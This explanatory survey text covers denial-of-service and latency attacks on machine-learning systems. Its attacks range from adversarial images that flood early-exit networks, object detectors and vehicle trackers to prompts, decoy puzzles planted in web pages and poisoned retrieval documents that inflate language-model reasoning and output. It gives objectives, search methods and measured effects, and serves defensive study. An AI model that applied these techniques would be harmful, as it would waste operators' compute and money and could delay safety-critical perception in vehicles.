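The DeepSloth paper tests an MSDNet split at its first exit, with the small first part on a device and the rest in the cloud. The device sends an image to the cloud only when the first exit isn't confident enough, and the round trip takes about 11 milliseconds. Without an attack, the device sends 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images, for average delays of 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack, it sends 96% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.97% of Tiny ImageNet images, and both averages rise to about 11 milliseconds.

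The abstract says that DeepSloth "amplifies the latency by 1.5–5×". This figure compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker takes per image on a data-centre graphics card, rather than with the victim's normal delay. The victim's delay rose about twentyfold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet. Even the twentyfold increase adds only about 10 milliseconds per image, which would matter in a tight control loop but in few other applications.

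### Adversarial training

The standard defence against altered images is adversarial training, in which the defender adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Hong, Kaya and colleagues tried it on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary misclassification attacks raised efficacy under DeepSloth from 0.01 to about 0.32. But it also made the network perform worse on clean images, where efficacy fell from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61 and accuracy fell from 89% to 72%.

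Training on DeepSloth images worked better against DeepSloth, with an efficacy of 0.44 under attack and 0.74 on clean images. But accuracy on clean images was again 72%, and misclassification attacks could lower it to as little as 14%. Even this network would do about twice as much computation under attack as on clean images. The researchers suggest flagging users whose queries skip the early exits unusually often.

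Early-exit language models have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues' survey describes a study in which ordinary misclassification attacks slowed an early-exit version of BERT, a text classifier, as a side effect. Such attacks often sped up early-exit image models. The survey also lists SAME, an attack that slowed several early-exit language models by up to a factor of five, and WAFFLE, a test of such models in which adversarial training failed as a defense. Cleaning up the input text, for instance with a conversational model, worked better.

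### GateDrain: filling a shared queue

In the split network, the attack delayed the person whose image had been altered. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attack can also harm other customers. Its system has a small classifier on the device, which takes 1.3 milliseconds, and a larger one in the cloud, which takes 27.4 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100. The device subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest and sends the image to the cloud if the difference is below 0.72. An image with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05 stays on the device, and one with 0.60 and 0.30 goes to the cloud.

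The attack shrinks this difference. Changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, which gave the cloud 2.16 times as much work per request. Changes of half a brightness step were enough to push nearly all images across the threshold, though an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store changes that small. An attacker who could see only whether an image went to the cloud, and who tried up to 30 random patterns on each, sent 88.5% of images there.

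A doubling of the work can cause a much longer wait if the cloud is already busy. In the main simulation, customers send 50 requests per second and the cloud can process about 36.5. If half of the requests come from attackers, the load on the cloud is

- without the attack: 50 × 0.46 = 23 requests per second, 63% of capacity
- with the attack: 25 × 0.46 + 25 × 1 = 36.5 requests per second, 100% of capacity

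Queues grow steeply near full capacity. In the simulation, the delay that only the slowest 1% of honest requests reaching the cloud exceed (the 99th percentile) rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of 10.46. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues stress that this factor applies to one configuration. It ranged from 2.26 to 12.8 when they changed only the arrival pattern of requests. The simulation uses processing times measured on the A100 but leaves out network delays. Honest customers would notice little in a cloud with plenty of spare capacity.

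An attacker who is free to choose which images to send can fill the queue more easily without this attack, by sending some of the 46% of ordinary images that go to the cloud anyway. Altering pixels matters when the attacker has to work with a given picture, for example from a tampered camera.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested twelve ways of cleaning the images before classification, including JPEG compression, blurring filters and added noise, but none was an effective defence. The best reduced the share sent to the cloud to 85.6%, and when the attacker accounted for the cleaning step, the share returned to at least 99.8% in every case.

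### RepetitionCurse: overloading a few experts

*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) slows down mixture-of-experts models by sending nearly all the tokens to the same few sub-networks, called experts. The attack doesn't need to make the model use more experts for each token.

This works because large services spread the experts over several graphics processors, and each layer must wait for the slowest one. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly published language model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Suppose each expert has its own processor and a prompt has 1,000 tokens. The tokens need 2,000 expert computations per layer, or 250 per processor if the load is even. If every token goes to the same two experts, two processors do 1,000 computations each while the other six are idle, and the expert computation takes four times as long. The whole model slows down by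 less, since the other parts of each layer don't depend on the routing.

A component called the router uses each token's internal representation to select the experts that process it. Ordinary text produces varied representations, which spread the load fairly evenly across experts. When a prompt repeats one token, the representations become almost identical and the router keeps selecting the same experts. Developers penalise uneven routing during training, but nothing enforces balance afterwards. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, and almost any token works if each expert has its own processor.

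However, the attacker can't choose which experts get overloaded. With only two processors, a layer's two busy experts may sit on different ones, and then nothing slows down. Spreading the experts across more processors makes the attack more reliable, but operators do this for efficiency.

Huang and colleagues measured the time until the model produces its first output token. On their cluster of eight processors, Mixtral-8x7B took 2.48 times as long when every request in a batch was an attack, and 1.61 times as long when half were. The mixed batch is closer to a real service, where an attack also delays ordinary requests in the same batch.

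The higher figure of 3.06 for the same model comes from a commercial service, where the average time to the first token was 5.3 seconds for normal prompts and 25.8 seconds for repetitive ones. The ratio is 4.9, and 3.06 is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. To avoid disrupting the service, the researchers sent few requests and timed only their own, so the figure measures the delay for the attack prompts, not for other customers. They also couldn't see how the provider had set up the model. Two models without experts, tested for comparison, had lower bounds of 1.16 and 0.64, so long repetitive prompts don't generally cause delays of this size.

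Operators could place the experts that attract repeated tokens on different processors. In a simulation with 16 processors, this lowered the researchers' measure of overload by 36.7% for one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Operators could also limit how many tokens each expert accepts. He et al. (2026) did this in *Capacity-Aware Inference* to even out the load, and made a version of Mixtral-8x7B 1.85 times as fast. Such a limit should also weaken the attack, but legitimate users' tokens in the same batch might then not reach the experts they need.

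## Object detection in vehicles: flooding the stages that filter and track boxes

A self-driving car has to find the vehicles and pedestrians in each camera frame within a fraction of a second. NMS and the tracker, which follows objects from one frame to the next, both do more work when the detector proposes more boxes. An attacker can therefore slow both by altering the picture so that the detector reports phantom objects. On desktop graphics cards, flooding NMS typically adds tens of milliseconds, while flooding the tracker can add a second or more.

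### How NMS works and what it costs

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overload*, divide NMS into four tasks:

1. It discards candidate boxes with low confidence.
2. It sorts the rest by confidence.
3. It takes the most confident box and measures how far each remaining box overlaps with it.
4. It deletes the boxes that overlap too much, and returns to step 3 with the most confident box still on the list.

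NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. The YOLO detectors have a default IoU limit of 0.45, so NMS would treat these two boxes as duplicates and delete the one with the lower confidence score.

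If no boxes overlap, NMS deletes nothing and compares every pair. For n boxes that makes

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

comparisons. Xia, Gao and Shi measured what this means in practice in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (2026), which introduces an attack called Groundswell. On a small version of YOLOv5, the strongest setting of the attack raised the number of candidates entering step 3 from 101 to 19,000. The number of possible pairs rises from 5,050 to about 180 million, a factor of almost 36,000. But on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, NMS took 30.7 milliseconds instead of 1.7, and the whole detector took 41.4 instead of 15.2.

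The pair count is an upper bound because a deleted box needs no further comparisons. Suppose the 19,000 boxes form 100 clusters of 190, and each box overlaps heavily with the others in its cluster and with no box outside it. The first pass compares one box with 18,999 others and deletes 189 of them, so the second pass starts with a shorter list. The 100 passes need about 960,000 comparisons in total.

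Running time also doesn't follow the number of comparisons closely. In the implementation that *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) describes, the GPU calculates many overlaps at once, and the CPU then removes the duplicates. NMS time starts to grow quadratically only above a certain number of boxes. The network in front of NMS takes the same time whatever the picture contains, so the whole detector slows down by a smaller factor than NMS does.

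The Groundswell timings are rough. Subtracting the NMS time from the total time leaves 13.5 milliseconds for a clean picture and 10.7 for an attacked one, although the network does the same work on both. Gu and colleagues also note in their survey that the Groundswell study's text gives a more than 300-fold increase in candidates and a 250% increase in time, while its table gives a 188-fold increase and a 172% increase.

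### Adding phantom boxes

In *Phantom Sponges* (2022), Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues compute one fixed pattern that an attacker can add to every frame. They choose the pattern to raise the confidence of as many candidates as possible above the threshold, to make the boxes small so that fewer overlap and NMS deletes fewer, and to keep the phantom boxes away from real objects so that the detector still finds those objects.

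The third aim conflicts with the other two. Xia and colleagues ran Phantom Sponges on their own hardware. Without the term that protects real objects, the attack produced 18,900 candidates and the total time was 39.8 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found in the clean pictures. With the strongest protection they tried, the detector found 63% of them, and the time fell to 24.9 milliseconds.

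Overload computes a separate change for each picture and places the phantoms where there are few objects. Chen and colleagues report that it made YOLOv5 take up to ten times as long per picture on an Nvidia NX, a small embedded computer. *Beyond PhantomSponges* by Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) reports up to 550% more time on a small YOLOv5, but this figure covers NMS alone.

Groundswell gets roughly the same results as Phantom Sponges, but each round of the search that prepares the attack took about 50 seconds instead of 250. In pictures from a car's camera, the top is mostly sky and the bottom is mostly road, while a middle band covering 30% of the picture contains over 71% of the objects. Groundswell alters only the top and the bottom. Its gentlest setting kept 64% of the real objects at a latency of 24.0 milliseconds, practically the same as Phantom Sponges.

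Xia and colleagues use 30 milliseconds as the latency limit for highly automated driving. In their tests, every attack setting that exceeded this limit also made the detector miss more than half of the real objects. Missing most of the surrounding vehicles is worse than a 26-millisecond delay, and an operator who checks the detections would notice the missing objects.

An attacker can also slow NMS without altering the picture, as Sistla, Wen and colleagues (2025) did by flipping 31 bits in the detector's parameters.

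### The EVADE evaluation

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues (2025) tested whether such attacks would work outside the laboratory and concluded that the current ones are "just fantasy". Their framework, EVADE, covers Phantom Sponges, Overload, *Beyond PhantomSponges* and an older attack called Daedalus. According to Gu and colleagues, the study involved 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, 3 data sets and 3 defences.

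The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so the attacker has to know exactly which model the car runs. The fixed patterns also failed on pictures from a different data set, even when both sets showed road traffic. Converting a model to another file format didn't stop the attacks, and Overload also still worked after conversion to 8-bit weights. Poor transfer matters less for cars that run an openly published detector, because an attacker can download the same weights.

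EVADE assessed delays indirectly, by timing NMS on each platform with artificial numbers of candidates and then working out how many an attack would need to use up a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. With NMS on a graphics processor, an attack would need more candidates than it can produce, because the model limits the number. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 candidates to NMS and YOLOv8 at most 8,000, so the 30,000 limit in the common Ultralytics software never takes effect. With NMS on a CPU, attacks on YOLOv5 could reach a delay of 2 seconds, while those on YOLOv8 stayed below 500 milliseconds.

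The Groundswell measurements agree with this. None of the attacks that Xia and colleagues ran on YOLOv8 produced more than 7,200 candidates, and the total time never exceeded 19 milliseconds. A better search could hardly do much more harm, because 7,200 is already 90% of the maximum.

The two studies differ mainly on how much delay a car can tolerate. The slowest Groundswell run took 41 milliseconds, which exceeds a 30-millisecond limit but not a 100-millisecond one. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 0.7 metres in the extra 26 milliseconds and 14 metres in half a second. Gu and colleagues note that no single deadline applies to all vehicles, because it depends on speed, braking distance and the rest of the system.

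One of EVADE's results is easy to misread because it depends on an Ultralytics software setting, the maximum number of detections that leave NMS. This is normally 300, but the four attacks were originally tested with it set to 30,000, which Monteuuis and colleagues consider unrealistic for most uses. When they lowered it from 300 to 10, the number of boxes after NMS under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 boxes for clean images.

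With this setting the count can't exceed 10. The software applies the limit only after NMS has processed all the candidates, so a low count doesn't show that NMS compared fewer boxes or finished sooner. The limit does ensure that the next stage, usually the tracker in a car, receives at most 10 boxes per frame, but it would also discard real objects in a busy street.

### How phantoms pile up in a tracker

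A detector treats every frame separately. A multi-object tracker links the detections, so that the car knows that a pedestrian in one frame is the same person as in the last. It keeps a list of tracks, one for each object it is following, and for each new frame it

1. predicts where each tracked object has moved, usually with a Kalman filter, which extrapolates from earlier positions and speed;
2. compares the predictions with the new boxes and pairs those that fit best;
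3. updates the paired tracks, starts new ones for boxes left over, and deletes tracks that have had no matching box for a set number of frames.

The waiting period in step 3 allows for a pedestrian who disappears briefly behind a parked van. It also lets phantoms accumulate. The comparisons in step 2 number

tracks × boxes

for each frame, so 20 tracks and 10 boxes need 200. Suppose the detector emits at most 300 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames. If an attacker fills every frame with 300 phantoms in new places, the list can grow to 9,000 tracks, and each frame then needs 2.7 million comparisons. The limit on boxes per frame still holds, but it doesn't limit the list.

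*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits this waiting period, during which a tracker keeps a track whose object has disappeared. Trackers usually confirm a new track only after the object has appeared in several consecutive frames. SlowTrack therefore shows phantoms in one region of the picture until the tracker has confirmed them, then moves to another region. It makes the first phantoms reappear before their waiting period ends, so the tracker keeps them.

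The attack finds the changes to each frame by minimising

L = λ₁ × L_score + λ₂ × L_area + λ₃ × L_match

where the λs are weights. L_score falls as the chosen phantoms gain confidence. L_area falls as their boxes shrink, which helps them survive NMS, and the attack leaves this term out if the detector has no NMS. L_match falls as reappearing phantoms come closer to the tracks they are meant to revive. A further penalty keeps the change to the picture small. Without L_score the attack had no effect on a tracker called SORT, and without either of the other two terms the increase in total delay was about 25% to 33% smaller. The attacker has to know the detector's weights but not the details of the tracker.

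Ma and colleagues tested the attack on four combinations of detector and tracker, using two sets of videos and three graphics cards. They report that it added, on average, 453.8 times the normal running time to tracking and 28.4 times to the whole pipeline. The pipeline slowed much less because tracking normally takes only a small part of the total time.

The average for tracking is high mainly because of one combination, FairMOT on a set of American driving videos, whose three results range from 1,573 to 2,648. Without them the average would be 210. The delays in milliseconds are easier to interpret. With SORT and YOLOv5 on an RTX 2080 Ti card, the whole pipeline took 1,082 milliseconds per frame under the attack, compared with 411 under Overload, 199 under Phantom Sponges and about 21 normally.

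Gu and colleagues cite a later measurement that showed a smaller effect on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer for vehicles and robots. SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks in ByteTrack, another common tracker, from 20.5 to 1,678. Tracking time rose by a factor of 43, from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, and a standard score for tracking accuracy fell from 57 to 1.

### The simulated crashes

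Ma and colleagues tested whether such delays would matter by running Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a driving simulator. They modelled the delay from their measurements and inserted it into the software, rather than feeding attacked pictures to the simulated car. They used two scenarios, a lane change by another vehicle and a junction with stop signs, and ran each combination of detector and tracker ten times in each.

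The car crashed in 95% of the runs with SlowTrack's delays, 41% with Overload's and 20% with those of Phantom Sponges. It never crashed without an attack. SlowTrack's abstract gives a crash rate of "around 30%" for earlier attacks, which is the average of the Overload and Phantom Sponges rates. Its introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack, but the table of results supports 95%.

Longer delays on the test videos did not always go with higher crash rates in the simulation. ByteTrack took 621 milliseconds per frame under SlowTrack on the 2080 Ti, and the car crashed in 80% and 90% of runs in the two scenarios. Another tracker, BoT-SORT, took 2,460 milliseconds under Phantom Sponges, but the car crashed in 40% and 50% of runs. Ma and colleagues don't explain why the longer delay came with fewer crashes. The simulation makes it plausible that delays of around a second are dangerous if the car has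 no fallback, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### TrackFlood and detectors without NMS

Newer detectors such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR don't use NMS. They are trained to propose a single box for each object, so there are no duplicates to remove. They also fill a fixed number of output slots for every picture, 8,400 in the YOLO models and 300 in RT-DETR, and an attacker can't change that number.

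The boxes still go to a tracker. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) raised the confidence of as many slots as possible and spread the phantom boxes across the picture, because boxes in the same place would merge into one track. They computed a fixed pattern for each detector, added it to driving videos that hadn't been used to compute it, and timed the processing on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors took between 0.99 and 1.01 times as long as usual, so any slowdown came from the tracker.

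The table gives total time relative to clean frames, and the share of frames that took longer than 33 milliseconds, the time available for each frame at 30 frames per second. The limits of 8 and 32 are in brightness steps per pixel, out of 255. DeepSloth and GateDrain also used a limit of 8.

| Detector | Tracker | Time, 8 steps | Late frames, 8 steps | Time, 32 steps | Late frames, 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
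| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 0% | 6.90 | 62% |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 0% | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 0% | 3.10 | 0% |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 0% | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 0% | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 0% | 2.19 | 78% |

At the usual limit of 8 brightness steps, the attack is measurable but harmless for these trackers. Large delays appear only at 32 steps, an eighth of the full brightness range. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues treat this level as a stress test. At that level, YOLOv10 output 238 objects per frame instead of about 6.

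The slowdown factor is a poor predictor of missed deadlines. With ByteTrack, YOLO26 became 3.1 times slower but never missed the deadline, while RT-DETR became 1.9 times slower and missed it on a quarter of the frames, because RT-DETR is a larger network and starts closer to the limit. With BoT-SORT and its camera-motion correction switched on, RT-DETR missed the deadline on 70% of frames even at 4 steps, where the attack added only 1% to the time, because that combination is too slow for this computer even without the attack.

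The factors also depend on the version of the pattern and the choice of frames. For RT-DETR with ByteTrack at 8 steps, the factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.22 across runs. All the times assume that the tracker starts after the detector finishes. If a car tracked objects in one frame while detecting them in the next, the extra work would not lower the frame rate until tracking took longer than detection. After that, the frame rate would fall as the tracker slowed.

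### From altered files to real cameras

Phantom Sponges, Overload, Groundswell, SlowTrack and TrackFlood all change the picture digitally, after the camera has taken it. Some of these studies time the result on the kind of computer a car might carry, so the delays are realistic, but the timings don't show how an attacker would get the pattern into the picture. Xia and colleagues propose a sticker on the lens or a projector, but they tested neither. Simulated darkness alone cut the number of candidates their pattern produced per picture from 15,505 to 6,132, though averaging over different brightness levels during the search raised this to 9,555.

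Two studies used projectors. One of them, *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues, 2025), introduced DetStorm. Gu and colleagues report that DetStorm raised the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. EVADE did not cover DetStorm because DetStorm's code wasn't public. Monteuuis, who also co-wrote the DetStorm paper, and his colleagues argue that the attack shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but they didn't test this.

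The other study, *SlowPerception* (2024), filmed from the viewpoint of a moving car and measured an average delay of 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks on the tracker's list. Tracking accounted for 99% of the delay and NMS for 1%. This fits EVADE's conclusion that NMS alone gives attackers little scope to cause delay on current hardware, and suggests the conclusion doesn't extend to trackers. SlowPerception's reported 97% collision rate comes from a simulator.

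None of the perception attacks that Gu and colleagues' survey compares had a full test on the road. CP-FREEZER came closest. It attacks cars that share sensor data by radio, and doesn't involve a camera. On a testbed with real vehicles, manipulated messages from another vehicle raised the processing time above 3 seconds per frame.

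## Language models: prompts that prolong answers and reasoning

In the Azure test, the slowest requests made the translator generate thousands of characters. Later attacks on language models directly target the length of the output, including the reasoning that some models generate before they answer. One of them, OverThink, multiplied the reasoning tokens used on a question by up to 46. The extra tokens cost money for whoever runs or pays for the model, but other users wait much longer only if the long answers use up shared memory.

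### Delaying the end of an answer

A language model first reads the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time. The total time is roughly

time to first token + output tokens × time per output token

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured 0.15 seconds to the first token and 35 milliseconds per output token for a small model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics card. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes about 7 seconds and a 4,000-token answer takes about 140 seconds.

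At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, including the end-of-sequence token. If that token had a probability of 0.5% at every step, the average answer would be 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200 tokens long. Lowering the probability to 0.025% would raise the average to 4,000 tokens. In real answers, the probability is tiny mid-sentence and high where the answer could naturally end, so an attacker has to lower it mainly at these possible endings.

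*NMTSloth* (2022) describes itself as the first systematic study of this weakness in machine translation. It searches for the smallest change to a sentence, such as one character or one token, that delays the end-of-sequence token until the translator reaches its output limit. Gu and colleagues report that a single such change increased CPU running time by 85% to 3,153% across three public translators, and energy use by almost the same percentages.

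Translation models' output limits were high enough for an attack to make translations much longer. Of 1,455 public translation models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 1,370 (94%) had a maximum output length between 500 and 600 tokens. With such a limit, a translation that would normally take 20 tokens can grow 25- to 30-fold.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues attacked general language models in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On* (2025). The original sponge search relied on trial and error because letters can't change gradually. Engorgio instead works with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Embeddings can change gradually, so a white-box attacker can calculate which changes make the end-of-sequence token less likely.

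Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, use the same idea against models that answer questions about videos. One part of their objective is to minimise

(1 ÷ K) × Σ −log(1 − p_k)

where p_k is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the k-th output token, and the sum runs over the first K tokens. A position where the model would very probably stop, with p_k = 0.9, adds 2.3 to the sum. A position with p_k = 0.01 adds only 0.01. The search therefore concentrates on the places where the answer would otherwise end.

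According to Gu and colleagues, Engorgio prompts made openly published models write 2 to 13 times as much as usual, and the answers typically reached more than 90% of the output limit. Finding one prompt for LLaMA-7B took 165 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card, and the attacker can reuse the prompt. The prompts also lengthened the output of models that others had fine-tuned from the attacked one, but by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5.

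It's less clear how reliably such prompts reach the length limit. In tests of a later attack, LoopLLM, the answers produced by older end-of-sequence attacks reached only about 20% of the limit, because a prompt's influence on the end-of-sequence token fades as the answer grows. LoopLLM instead gets the model to repeat itself, and its answers reached more than 90% of the limit.

### What the output limit allows

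If an answer normally has 200 tokens and the operator limits output to 4,000 tokens, no prompt can make the answer more than 20 times as long. If the operator raises the limit to 32,000 tokens, the same attack could make it up to 160 times as long. The increase in length that a paper reports therefore depends on the operator's limit and the normal length of the answer as much as on the attack.

Tang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions and limited answers to 512 tokens. One of their models normally answered in 2 tokens, so its answers could become at most 256 times longer. They report that the number of tokens rose more than 205-fold and running time more than 15-fold. Running time presumably rose less because the model has to process the video however short its answer is.

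Averaging can make such factors even larger. On a set of driving videos, the attack raised another model's average answer from 28.4 to 333.5 tokens, a factor of 11.7, but the reported factor is 67. The researchers probably calculated a factor for each video and averaged those, which gives great weight to videos that originally got one-word answers. By the same measure, random noise lengthened the answers fivefold, although the average answer grew by only 10%.

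Some papers also report ratios with the wrong denominator. ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models, has a reported ratio of 286.7, but Gu and colleagues point out that this compares the model's output with the attacker's prompt. The attack used 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries.

### OverThink: decoy problems in the text a model reads

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and the user often sees only the answer. The number of steps varies widely with the question, so operators have to allow for thousands of tokens that most questions don't need.

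In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues prolong a reasoning model's work by placing decoy problems in text that an application will later give it. Suppose a user asks an assistant when a bridge opened, and the assistant finds a web page that contains both the date and a difficult logic puzzle. The model works through the puzzle as well as the question, so the user gets the right date but waits unusually long for it.

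The largest increases in reasoning tokens were 46-fold on SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions), 27-fold on FreshQA (questions about current facts) and 12-fold on MuSR (reasoning about longer stories). This order may be partly because questions that normally need more reasoning leave less room for a large proportional increase. The increase reached 12.7-fold in initial experiments with coding agents and 2.7-fold with images. All of these figures are maximums from tests on up to 200 samples per data set.

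The factor of 46 comes from decoys that an attacker can put on a page about any subject. For decoys that fit the surrounding text, Gu and colleagues report a maximum factor of 7.8. A reader would find these harder to spot, but their effect is much weaker.

The attacker publishes the decoy once and pays nothing when somebody else's assistant reads it. The company that operates the assistant usually pays, because commercial providers generally charge for reasoning tokens as they do for other output. At $1.50 per million output tokens, 500 tokens of reasoning cost 0.075 cents, and 46 times as many cost 3.45 cents. A company that handles a million such questions a day would pay $34,500 instead of $750 if every question had the maximum increase. If the company runs the model on its own hardware, solving the decoy puzzles uses its electricity and graphics card time.

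Kumar, Roh and colleagues tested text filtering, paraphrasing and guardrails against prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads), and found them largely ineffective. A decoy can be a puzzle with no forbidden content, which probably makes it hard to recognise. A cap on reasoning tokens would limit the damage even if the decoy went undetected.

The attack works, however, only if the assistant retrieves the page. *CODE* (2026) criticises OverThink for leaving out the connection between what a system retrieves and how the model then reasons. CODE poisons the document collection that the system searches and uses contradictions to prolong the reasoning. RA-ICA also plants documents that the system is likely to retrieve. Gu and colleagues report that it raised token use by up to 13.1 times, succeeded in more than 90% of cases and left the answers intact. Both attacks still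 require the collection to accept the planted documents and the retrieval system to rank them highly.

### Searching for expensive prompts through an ordinary account

Instead of planting documents, an attacker can query a commercial service directly and keep the prompts that bring back the most tokens.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for 20-token prompts that produce long answers. If each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, a prompt has about 82,000, far too many to search by trial and error. The attack therefore varies only 20 numbers and uses a fixed random matrix to expand them to the full set. For each of the 20 positions, it then finds the nearest real token in the vocabulary of a published model. It sends the resulting text to the target, records the length of the answer, and concentrates the next round on the region that produced the longest answers.

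The search worked on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with the output limited to 4,096 tokens. On four of them, it found a prompt whose answer reached this limit after the models had written only about 10,000 tokens in total. The other models took up to 100,000 tokens. At mid-2025 prices, Li and colleagues put the cost at about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1, 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for an OpenAI model.

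Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, use a genetic algorithm to alter mathematics problems. Earlier work had shown that reasoning models tend to repeat their reasoning when a problem lacks necessary information. The researchers split each problem into its premises and its final question, then delete premises, add unrelated ones, or swap premises and questions between problems. A problem about apples may then end with a question about the speed of a train. They call the method hierarchical because it works on both whole questions and single premises.

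The fitness of a problem is

α × length score + (1 − α) × hesitation score

where the second score counts words that signal doubt or self-correction in the model's reasoning. The researchers standardise both scores within each round, so that neither dominates merely because its numbers are larger. Counting these words helped the search find longer answers. On competition problems, the average answer had 6,258 tokens when the search used length alone (α = 1) and 18,315 tokens with α = 0.7.

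The table gives the average output length relative to ordinary problems, calculated from the published token counts. For the "premise missing" columns, people removed a necessary premise by hand, without any search. SVAMP and GSM8K contain school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model | SVAMP, premise missing | SVAMP, attack | GSM8K, premise missing | GSM8K, attack | MATH, premise missing | MATH, attack |
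|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 17.8 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3.5 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.6 | 14.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The increase of up to 26.1-fold given in the abstract compares DeepSeek-R1's longest answer under attack on MATH (12,206 tokens) with its longest ordinary answer (467 tokens). Most average increases are far lower. On DeepSeek-R1, simply leaving out a premise achieves about half of the effect or more and requires no queries. Hard problems also produce long answers without any attack. Qwen3-Thinking's longest answer to an ordinary MATH problem was 9,016 tokens, while its average under attack was 13,007.

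Both searches are cheap. The genetic search takes about 60 queries per model. If each answer had 8,817 tokens, the average for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH under attack, 60 answers would cost about $1.14 at the price Li and colleagues give for that model. ThinkTrap only needs the length of the answer, while the genetic search also needs readable reasoning to count hesitation words. Some commercial services hide or summarise that reasoning.

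An attacker can avoid this problem by searching on an open model and sending the results to a closed one. Wang, Cao and colleagues evolved problems on Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run cheaply. On SVAMP, these problems made the answers of the four larger models 2.3 to 8.1 times as long. The baselines are puzzling, however, because DeepSeek-R1's average answer to ordinary SVAMP problems has 685 tokens in this test but 202 in the main experiment. Its lengthened answers are 3.6 times as long as the first baseline and 12 times as long as the second.

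ThinkTrap prompts transfer less well between models than broken mathematics problems do. Li and colleagues tested prompts found on a small Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on output from DeepSeek-R1. Answers from other Llama models stayed below 800 tokens, and unrelated models mostly gave short answers too. Models of other families that had been through the same fine-tuning often exceeded 4,096 tokens. This suggests that the weakness came from the fine-tuning examples rather than the architecture. Broken mathematics problems may transfer better because they exploit a behaviour common to many reasoning models, whereas ThinkTrap finds odd strings that trigger long answers from a particular model.

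All of these target models date from 2025 or earlier, so the factors may not hold for current ones.

An attacker who uses a commercial service normally pays for the tokens, which limits the harm to the provider. A provider that charges more per token than it spends profits from each long answer. It loses money if it offers free access, as some providers did for the open models in the ThinkTrap tests, or if the long answers slow the service and drive away other customers.

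### How a server shares its memory

A language model stores what it needs to know about earlier tokens in the KV cache, which holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer. Without the cache, the model would have to recompute them at each step. The size of the cache for one request is

2 × tokens × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where key-value heads are parallel parts of a layer that each keep their own keys and values. For a model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, this comes to about 147 kilobytes per token. A request with 8,000 tokens then takes up 1.2 gigabytes. On a 48-gigabyte card that uses 90% of its memory and holds 16 gigabytes of weights, there is room for about 23 such requests.

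A server processes many requests at once and generates one token for each at every step. In older systems, a batch of requests stayed together until the longest answer was complete, so one long answer delayed all the others. Modern systems use continuous batching, in which a request leaves the batch as soon as its answer is complete and a waiting request takes its place at the next step. If a batch has 16 places and an attacker's request occupies one for 4,000 steps, the other 15 remain available for ordinary users.

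Wang, Fan and colleagues argue that this makes most attacks on output length harmless to other users. As long as there is enough memory and the server isn't close to its full load, they calculate that the average extra wait for the first token is at most

prefill time of the attacker's request ÷ places in the batch

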